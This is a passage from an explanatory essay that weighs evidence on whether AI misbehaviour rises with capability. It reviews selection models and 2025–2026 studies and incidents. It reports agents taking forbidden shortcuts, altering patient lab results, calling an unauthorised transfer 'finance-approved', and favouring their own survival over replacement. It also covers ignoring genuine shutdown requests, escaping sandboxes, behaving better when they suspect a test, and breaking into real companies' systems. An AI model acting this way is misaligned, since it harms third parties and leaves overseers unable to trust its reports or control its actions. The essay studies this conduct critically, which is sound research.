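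This shows that a model could predict human motives without sharing them, but not that it will. Before releasing a model, companies also train it beyond text prediction to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. They make that character out of patterns the model learned from human writing.

There is some evidence that models behave as if they had a conscience. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes a report in which Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would get the author "punished". The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when Anthropic said that positive grades would lead to punishment. The models seem to have been sparing the author, although they may also have taken the mention of punishment as a hint about which grade Anthropic wanted.

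If this was kindness, it made the grading less honest. A model that distorts its reports to protect someone could also distort them to keep another AI from being retrained. So even an inherited conscience might make a system harder to supervise.

A model could also learn ambition from human writing, which is full of people who seize thrones, ruin rivals and lie to keep their jobs. Even a system that faithfully copied the usual mix of human motives wouldn't be safe at every level of power. Cortés and the slaveholders had human consciences and still used their advantages against other people. So we can't tell from a model's training on human writing which human motives will guide it when it has a lot to gain and people can't stop it.

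### Competition between AI systems

Natural selection could also act on AI after people have built it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, and that species which help other species usually lose out to selfish ones. Hendrycks expects corporations and militaries to feel pressure to use whichever AI gives them an edge, and expects this to produce systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

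*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. The definition doesn't require anyone to intend this, so an AI that puts people out of work counts as selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is.

Human Progress replies that AI is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. Most dogs are friendly because people chose which dogs could breed and didn't choose the ones that bit them. People also choose which AI systems to train and release, rather than leaving them to compete in the wild, and most customers want systems that are friendly and accurate. On this view, AI becomes dangerous if people no longer control its reproduction.

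Selection makes wild animals selfish because helping other species rarely helps them reproduce. AI systems compete too, but whether competition makes them selfish depends on which traits help them win. People could lose control of the outcome even while they choose the winners. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while humans allocate resources. If deceiving the human evaluators makes a system more successful than its real ability alone would, selection favours both ability and deception.

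### When selection favours helpful AI

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a paper dated 18 November, use a mathematical model to find out when this would be true. The model makes these assumptions:

- Copies of an AI that follow the same policy form a lineage. Each copy either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping humans or spends everything on making more copies.
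- In each generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment, there is a probability *p* that a failure hits the whole lineage at once. A flaw that all the copies share could cause this.
- After a failure, humans restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*.
- The lineage can also recover partly by itself. Its own capacity to do so is *h*, measured as a fraction of what humans can provide.

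An unhelpful lineage grows faster in normal times, but if it depends entirely on humans and they never restore unhelpful copies, the first failure wipes it out. Helping people therefore works like insurance. If humans offer restoration but no other reward, and *s* is above one half, selection favours a lineage whose copies help this fraction of the time:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1).

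A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. If failures hit in 2% of generations and helping costs 10% of a copy's resources, the formula gives the following results:

| Humans' accuracy (*s*) | AI's own recovery capacity (*h*) | How often selection favours helping |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | Never |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | Never |

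Even when AI depends completely on people and they make no mistakes, selection favours helping them only a fifth of the time. Butler was right that dependence can lead to kindness, but in this example it leads to only a little.

Regular rewards work far better. If people can identify helpful copies with 90% accuracy and give them an extra 12.5% of their normal output, the reward makes up for what the copies lose by helping, and selection favours helping all the time. This is close to the market that Human Progress describes, in which customers pay for friendly AI. But the reward has to go to the systems that help. If a lineage cures a disease and healthier people then support all AI systems equally, its selfish rivals benefit just as much.

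Lo and Zhao find several ways this arrangement can break down. AI lineages may invest in recovering without people, or become so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. People may leave it to others to check which systems are helpful, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Selection may also favour AIs that give some help, but less than humans need to survive. When one simulation was run 1,000 times from the same starting point, humans came out ahead within ten human generations in only 52% of runs, depending on the chance timing of failures.

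In the model, people do better if AI can't recover from failures without them. Each failure then does more damage to AI as the human population shrinks, so AI can't drive humans to extinction.

Punishing unhelpful systems favours those that really help only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and human evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time. If the penalty for unhelpfulness is below about 12% of a system's growth, openly selfish systems grow fastest. If it is above about 56%, pretenders grow fastest, because helpful systems sometimes get punished by mistake and successful pretenders never do.

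Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. Their model describes behaviour but not goals, so it doesn't cover a system that plans a treacherous turn.

Selection in the model can also be very slow. In three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, AI typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to the behaviour that selection favoured. At two generations a year, that is at least 300 years. Developers can change a model's behaviour much faster by retraining it, so over the next few decades their choices probably matter more than gradual selection. That could change if AIs designed their own successors, because, as Harris points out, they would make directed changes instead of relying on random mutations.

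The model shows that competition needn't favour selfish AI as long as people control the rewards and can tell which systems deserve them. This doesn't refute Hendrycks, who also proposes ways to counteract selection, such as designing AI's motivations carefully and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

### What would settle each inference

| Inference | What follows | What doesn't follow | Missing fact |
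|---|---|---|---|
| AI didn't evolve, so it has no drive to dominate. | There is no evolutionary reason to expect an inborn drive for rank or survival. | AI won't seek power as a means or learn to seek it in training. | How reliably developers can set a system's goals |
| Evolution led to contraception, so training will produce unintended goals. | Training can reward the right behaviour and still produce the wrong goal. | It usually will, or the wrong goal will be disastrous. | Whether tests can reveal what a system would do with a real chance to take control |
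| Models learn from human writing, so they inherit human motives. | Models may act with something like human ambition or conscience. | Conscience will win, or ambition will. | Which motives survive further training and guide behaviour when the stakes are high |
| Competition will select for self-serving AI. | Selection favours whatever helps a system spread, which can include deception. | Self-serving AI must win. | Whether people will keep control of AI's reproduction and recognise helpful systems |

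## Experiments on whether misbehaviour grows with AI capability

AI models vary widely in ability, so researchers can check whether the more capable ones behave worse. If greater intelligence leads to threatening goals, more capable models should more often resist shutdown, protect their goals and take resources without permission. If goals depend mainly on training, some very capable models should behave well and some weaker ones badly.

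Such tests try to measure propensity (what a system tends to do when it has a choice) rather than capability (what it is able to do), but the two are hard to separate. A model that never breaks into a locked account may be choosing not to, or it may not know how. Misbehaviour could therefore rise with capability even if the models' motives stayed the same.

### What can distort the results

Safety training can hide a tendency for misbehaviour to increase with capability. Suppose that without this training a small model would misbehave in 20% of tests and a large one in 40%. If the training prevents half of the small model's misbehaviour and three quarters of the large one's, both end up at 10%. Tests on the finished models measure the 10%, which matters to customers, but they don't reveal the 20% and 40%, which are more relevant to whether intelligence brings bad goals.

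*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) discusses three further problems. A model in an obviously fictional scenario may be playing a role, and human writing contains many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. A model with ambiguous instructions may break a rule because it has misunderstood what its user wants. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

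Awareness of being tested could even reverse a trend. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it thinks a situation is real, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, which happens with probability *t*. The test then measures

(1 − *t*) × *r*.

A small model that misbehaves 6% of the time and never recognises tests would show a 6% misbehaviour rate in testing. A larger model that would otherwise misbehave 10% of the time, but recognises half the tests and behaves well in them, would show a 5% rate and look safer than the small model despite being more dangerous.

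Early evidence of a trend came from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which tested models on large sets of questions written by language models. Larger models more often gave answers that expressed a desire to acquire resources and keep their current goals. Answers from models with more training on human feedback also expressed a stronger desire to avoid being shut down.

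These results fit the prediction, but a model's statements about itself are weak evidence of how it will act. Perez and colleagues also found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them, so some of the answers may have reflected cues in the questions. Today's answers may be skewed the other way. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety training may teach models to deny any wish to survive without changing how they act. Most newer studies therefore look at behaviour.

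### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from January, tested whether AI models fail like this or whether their mistakes are a "hot mess" that serves no goal at all. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

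error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each answer four times:

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| B | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
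| C | 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Models A and B are equally inaccurate, but A always errs in the same direction, as a system with a wrong goal might. No single wrong target would explain B's answers. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

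Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of the models' error that came from variance. The pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both sets were about equally accurate. This suggests that it doesn't arise only because harder questions tend to need more reasoning.

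Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got bigger, bias shrank faster than variance, meaning that they got better at identifying the right target faster than they got better at pursuing it consistently.

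A model can become less consistent by this measure and still be safer. For example, a small model with a bias² of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20 gets half its error from variance. A larger model with a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08 gets 80% of its error from variance, but its consistent error, the bias², is only a tenth as big.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. An accident can kill many people, but those who clean it up face no opponent, whereas an agent with a wrong goal may look for another way to reach it when someone gets in its way. Inconsistent failure, however harmful, is therefore unlikely to lead to the permanent loss of control that the extinction argument predicts.

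The results count against the idea that AI models automatically become single-minded as they become more capable. They don't rule out a wrong goal, because the experiments measured answers rather than goals. A model that always gives the wrong capital for Australia has a bias, but it isn't pursuing a goal. Conversely, an agent with a steady bad goal could look inconsistent if it acted on that goal only when it thought nobody was watching.

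The tasks also left little room for a conflict of interest. Measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, so Hägele and colleagues relied mostly on exam questions and computer code that they could check automatically. They believe the training objectives matched what people wanted on these tasks. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, this mistake will account for most of the error as models improve and other sources of error shrink.

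Variance is also easier to remove than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's attempts at a question, the variance was divided by the number of attempts and the bias stayed the same. In the example of the larger model, averaging eight attempts would cut the variance from 0.08 to 0.01, and its share of the error from 80% to 33%. Averaging is rarely possible when an agent acts in the real world, because it can't undo an action such as a payment and try again. But companies have good reason to find other ways to make their agents reliable, and the more they succeed, the larger the share of the remaining failures that will be consistent.

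### Breaking rules to finish a job

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues looked more directly for the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. They gave ten models seven realistic computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team was running out of credits for its cloud services. The agent could scale the services down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included disabling shutdown controls and using someone else's account.

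Each job came in eight versions, and each model did each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut, but excluding those barely changes the rate (68 of 1,260 runs, or 5.4%).

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 66.3% of the cases. Each took the shortcut in about 17% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are roughly as capable as Gemini 3 Flash, so capability can't explain the difference. Differences in how the companies trained their models probably do, although the experiment wasn't designed to identify which ones.

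The models took the shortcut far more often when they needed it. They took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official route was open and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked, a rise of 15.7 percentage points. When the shortcut was permitted but useless, they took it in 1 of 210 runs, compared with 17 when it was permitted and useful.

Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, but they may still have been weighing up what they stood to gain. The coffee robot's inequality predicts the same result, because while the official route is open, the shortcut adds almost nothing to the chance of success, however much is at stake. Combining high stakes with a blocked route would have been a better test, but the experiment never did this.

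The models were mostly trying to do what their users had asked. A review by AI models confirmed a deliberate shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of these, the model had tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against the users. Some final reports were misleading, though. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved".

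Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts contained clear signs that a model suspected it was being tested, but a model could have had suspicions that it didn't write down.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025; later updated with newer models) put agents under more pressure. In each of 40 scenarios, an agent had a performance target that it could hardly meet without breaking a rule. In one scenario, the agent had to recruit 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial but found only 30. The model MiniMax M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients so that they would qualify.

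A panel of AI judges decided which runs involved intentional violations. The rates for 12 models ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. These rates are much higher than those in *Instrumental Choices*, partly because Li and colleagues designed every scenario to tempt the agent. They also measured behaviour closer to cheating than to seeking power.

The rate of violations varied widely with the setting. In two scenarios, agents had to check whether experimental data met statistical thresholds and then write a report. Models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. If the violations came from a general desire to win at any cost, the two rates should have been much closer.

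GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in the first study but broke the rules in 21.2% of runs in the second. No single test can establish how likely a model is to misbehave, because the result depends on which temptations the researchers think of.

### Replacement and shutdown

Migliarini and colleagues tested whether models favour their own survival without asking them about it. A model sees the test scores of an AI system that a company is using and of a slightly better one that could replace it, and must recommend keeping the old system or switching. In one version the model plays the old system, and in the other it plays the replacement. The scores are the same in both versions, so a consistent judge should give the same advice.

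The "self-preservation rate" is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it plays that system but recommends switching when it plays the replacement. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40%. They warned about the cost and risk of switching when they played the old system but dismissed the same concerns when they played the replacement.

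The study also reports each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Grok 4 Fast scored 85.7% on GPQA and had a self-preservation rate of 77.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83.4% and had a rate of 3.5%. Mistral Nemo, one of the weakest models, had a rate of 76.9%. Across all 23 models, the correlation between GPQA score and self-preservation rate is about −0.2. The more capable models tended to favour themselves slightly less, but with so few models this could easily be chance.

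More reasoning reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. We'd expect the opposite if thinking harder led a model to discover that it ought to survive. But reasoning might also help a model realise it is being tested, and Migliarini and colleagues found signs of this in some transcripts.

Role-play is a serious problem for this study. A model that simply argued for whichever side it was given would also get a high self-preservation rate, even if it had no preference about the outcome.

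Migliarini and colleagues tried to address this by also asking the models for a neutral opinion. Models usually gave advice close to their neutral opinion when they played the replacement, but the models with the highest rates departed from it when they played the old system. So the bias comes mainly from resisting replacement, which we wouldn't expect if the models were simply arguing for whichever system they played. A model might still have learned from human writing that people about to lose a job usually object.

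A low rate on the main test doesn't always show good judgement either, because a model could get one by agreeing to every replacement. In a test with real product names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with worse scores.

Shutdown tests examine what an agent does when it is about to be stopped. In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish simple maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that the instructions were ambiguous. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, who describe the exchange, accept that ambiguity and sensitivity to wording can explain much of the effect. When an agent is told both to finish a job and to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority.

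In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (October 2026) reduced the ambiguity by giving agents a way to check whether a request to stop was genuine. They inserted such a request partway through recorded programming jobs and measured how seven recent models responded. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time on the three sets of jobs. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, had the highest rate on any set, at 11.7%. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5, among the most capable of the seven, never exceeded 0.3%.

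When agents could not check the request, they usually complied less. On one set of jobs, Qwen's non-compliance rate rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Some of this resistance may be sensible, because a stranger could plant a false request to sabotage an agent's work. When Biyani and colleagues hid 32 false requests in files and data, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of them and Fable 5 obeyed one.

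But doubts about the request don't explain every refusal. In tests based on real developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures to comply came after the agent had confirmed the request was genuine. Agents often wrote that they wanted to finish the job. After a warning that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

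This looks like a weak form of the coffee robot's reason for staying on. The agent carries on because it has work to do, but it doesn't try to disable anyone. Biyani and colleagues note that they didn't test whether an agent would prevent people from asking it to stop, or whether it would resist harder for a goal it had picked up in training than for a user's programming job.

### Stronger and weaker models from the same family

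Comparing two models from the same company removes some, but not all, of the differences in training. The table shows misbehaviour rates for six such pairs.

| Weaker and stronger model | Behaviour | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Breaking rules to meet a target (Li and colleagues) | 28.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Breaking rules to meet a target (Li and colleagues) | 43.8% | 28.8% |
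| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Taking a shortcut (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) | 17.3% | 16.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Self-preservation (Migliarini and colleagues) | 54.8% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5-Mini | Self-preservation (Migliarini and colleagues) | 28.5% | 46.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Self-preservation (Migliarini and colleagues) | 13.8% | 3.5% |

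The stronger model did worse in two of the six comparisons and better in four, although two of those four differences are tiny. Which of the gpt-oss models did better varied between tests.

The larger gpt-oss model broke the rules more often. Li and colleagues found that it read the source code of its tools and discovered settings it could exploit, whereas the smaller model ran the tools as they were and accepted the result. The smaller model may have been no more honest, just less able to find a way to cheat. Limited ability may also explain why Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate of intentional violations. The judges gave it the third-worst average score for severity, which suggests that many of its other runs involved negligence or mistakes.

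Li and colleagues also compared models with their predecessors in nine product families. The rate of violations rose in four families and fell in five. Only two changes were too large to put down to chance, and both were increases. The rate rose from 6.3% in GPT-5.1 to 21.2% in GPT-5.5, and from 40% in Grok 4.1 to 62.8% in Grok 4.20. These increases are the best evidence here that misbehaviour can grow with capability. But violations became clearly less severe on average in three other families, and Claude Opus's violation rate fell from 1.3% to zero.

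In these results, misbehaviour does not consistently rise or fall with capability, and findings from other kinds of safety research are also mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects findings on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. One type of jailbreak works more easily on larger models. Some larger models trained on human feedback are harder to trick, and in other studies size makes no difference.

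The mixed results are hard to reconcile with the claim that greater intelligence must bring threatening behaviour, since some of the most capable models had the lowest rates of misbehaviour. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because none of these models had a realistic chance of taking control of anything important. They can't rule out a treacherous turn by a system that had such a chance. More capable systems may also be harder for people to supervise. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites research in which overseers succeeded less often as the gap in ability between them and the system grew. Even if the rate of misbehaviour stayed at 5%, it could then become more dangerous because people would catch less of it.

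### What "weakly plausible" means

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues assessed how well 19 studies support the claim that AI systems have eight properties that could lead to a loss of human control, such as self-preservation, strategic deception and the ability to copy themselves. In their review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible" overall.

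The label "weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence for a property, not how likely or how common the property is. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of the property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They then combined the quality of the evidence with its direction. Good evidence for a property makes it "highly plausible", weaker evidence for it makes it "weakly plausible", and very poor or contradictory evidence makes it "speculative".

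Six of the eight properties, including self-preservation, were rated weakly plausible. A model's ability to copy itself was rated speculative because two studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, was rated weakly implausible.

The conclusion about self-preservation rests on only two studies. In both, models faced artificial crises and received strong hints about what was at stake, so role-play or obedience to instructions could explain the results. None of the 19 studies received the top rating for how likely its results are to hold in the real world.

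The labels depend partly on how strict the reviewers are. Uuk and colleagues estimate that stricter reviewers would have called self-preservation speculative, and more generous ones would have called strategic deception highly plausible. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet the evidence for loss of control was still weak.

Better evidence may be hard to get, because nobody can safely give an AI system a real chance to take control. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn against reading weak evidence as a sign that the risk is small.

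The review covers models available up to mid-2025, and all the models in *Instrumental Choices* and *ShutdownMod* are newer. Uuk and colleagues say that weak evidence about one generation of AI does not rule out any behaviour in a more capable one.

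## Tests and incidents involving the most capable models of 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any that Uuk and colleagues reviewed. AI agents also broke into real computer systems several times this year. If greater intelligence brings threatening intentions, signs of this might already be appearing.

### Successive Claude models

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

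In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models reached outside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can use. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox for the test. Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials, such as passwords, in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, released in September, and 39% for Mythos 5, released in June.

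The models became more capable over the same months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that it did at least as well as Mythos 5 in the company's cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". The rate fell by more than 90% as ability rose, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if intelligence itself made models break out.

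The fall looks steeper because it starts from an unusually badly behaved model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as an outlier on tests of reckless behaviour and biased reasoning. METR (2026) judged the model's abilities a roughly on-trend advance, so a sudden jump in intelligence doesn't explain why it behaved so badly.

Training probably explains why Anthropic's models sometimes twist evidence to justify carrying on with a task. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause, but it found that more alignment training made the models less likely to do this. This supports the view that a model's goals depend more on how developers train it than on how clever it is.

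### Cheating at different companies

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public record of its safety tests in December. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

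The table shows the rates for eight of the 20 models. Four come directly from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
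| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Ability doesn't explain why some of the most capable models cheat more than others. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reports that these two models score about the same on its benchmark index, but Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often. When Epoch's staff graded both models on tasks from their own work, Fable 5.2 scored about 82% and Astra about 65%.

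Further down the table, the weaker models seem to cheat more. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from an older generation and Google's line of smaller, faster models, cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, generally trail the best closed models, and those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among those that cheated most. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The company that trained a model therefore predicts how often it cheats better than small differences in ability do.

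A less reassuring explanation for the strongest models' low rates is that they can do most ordinary tasks honestly, so they have less need to cheat. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, agents rarely took a forbidden shortcut unless the official route was blocked. Strong models might therefore cheat much more on tasks that are hard for them.

Other tests also rank the models differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative set of experiments in which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, whereas Gray Swan found no difference between them. At first, peralice thought that the automatic graders had made mistakes and that Fable 5.2 was even more honest than this. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code. Cheating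 by a more capable model may be harder to spot, which would make its measured rate too low.

### Models that suspect a test

Today's strongest models often suspect they are being tested, and may behave better because of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning.

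How much this matters depends on how often suspicion holds a model back. Rearranging the formula for a test's measured rate, (1 − *t*) × *r*, gives the *r* that would produce Mythos 5.2's 3.1%:

*r* = 3.1% / (1 − *t*).

| Share of runs in which suspicion holds the model back (*t*) | Rate at which it would otherwise misbehave (*r*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

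If *t* were 92%, Mythos 5.2 would be as prone to leave its sandbox as Mythos 5 appeared to be, and its apparent improvement would come entirely from suspecting that it was being tested. AISI's figure of 96% is higher, but it almost certainly overstates *t*, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it and act no differently. The figure also comes from a different test.

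The 43% comes from an Anthropic audit discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviewed each transcript, and a judge then decided whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. If the same shares applied to the sandbox test, and awareness always improved behaviour, then without that awareness Mythos 5.2 would misbehave at a rate of 5.4% and Opus 5.5 at 5.2%. Mythos 5.2 would then be no better than Opus 5.5, but both would still be far better than Mythos 5.

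Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how far, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changes what its models do. One of peralice's experiments gives a rough idea of the effect. Telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may have taken the line as a hint about what its user wanted, but a model that needs such a hint to be honest can't be relied on without one.

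A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse. If it thinks it is in a hacking exercise, it may attack anything it can reach, because breaking into a simulated company harms nobody. If it thinks someone is testing its ethics, it has a reason to behave well. The measured rates could therefore be too low or too high.

Some models now recognise simulations so often that researchers can't interpret the results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) left GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments for this reason. They also suggest that Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test.

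### Incidents in Anthropic's tests

Evidence also comes from incidents in which agents reached real people and companies. Anthropic analysed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to find hidden data on a fictional target's computers. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

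Each incident also involved some misjudgement by the model:

- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model was much less likely to continue.
- **An internal research model** broke into outsiders' accounts after wrongly concluding that it was on a copy of the internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, although in most reruns it carried on.
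- **An early version of Opus 4.6** broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task. This hardly suggests that it was determined to keep running.
- **Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real company's database.

The research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, but its outputs included some concern about the consequences and a later admission that its reasoning had been biased. This difference is further evidence that similarly capable models can behave differently.

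Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. It kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that it might do harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to write that it might do harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

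During the same exercise, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. Nobody had given it the goal of getting money. It looked for money because that would help it finish the exercise, which is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. In terms of the coffee robot's inequality, the model gave too little weight to *c*, the cost of harming people.

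In all four incidents, a set-up error gave the model the opportunity, and eagerness to complete the task seems to explain why the model went as far as it did. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity. But Anthropic has an interest in reaching this conclusion, and it has already revised an earlier one. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. By September it thought the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever would let them continue. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

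Newer models also do much better in a simulated replay of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A 30% rate is still high for an action this serious.

### An incident at the UK AI Security Institute

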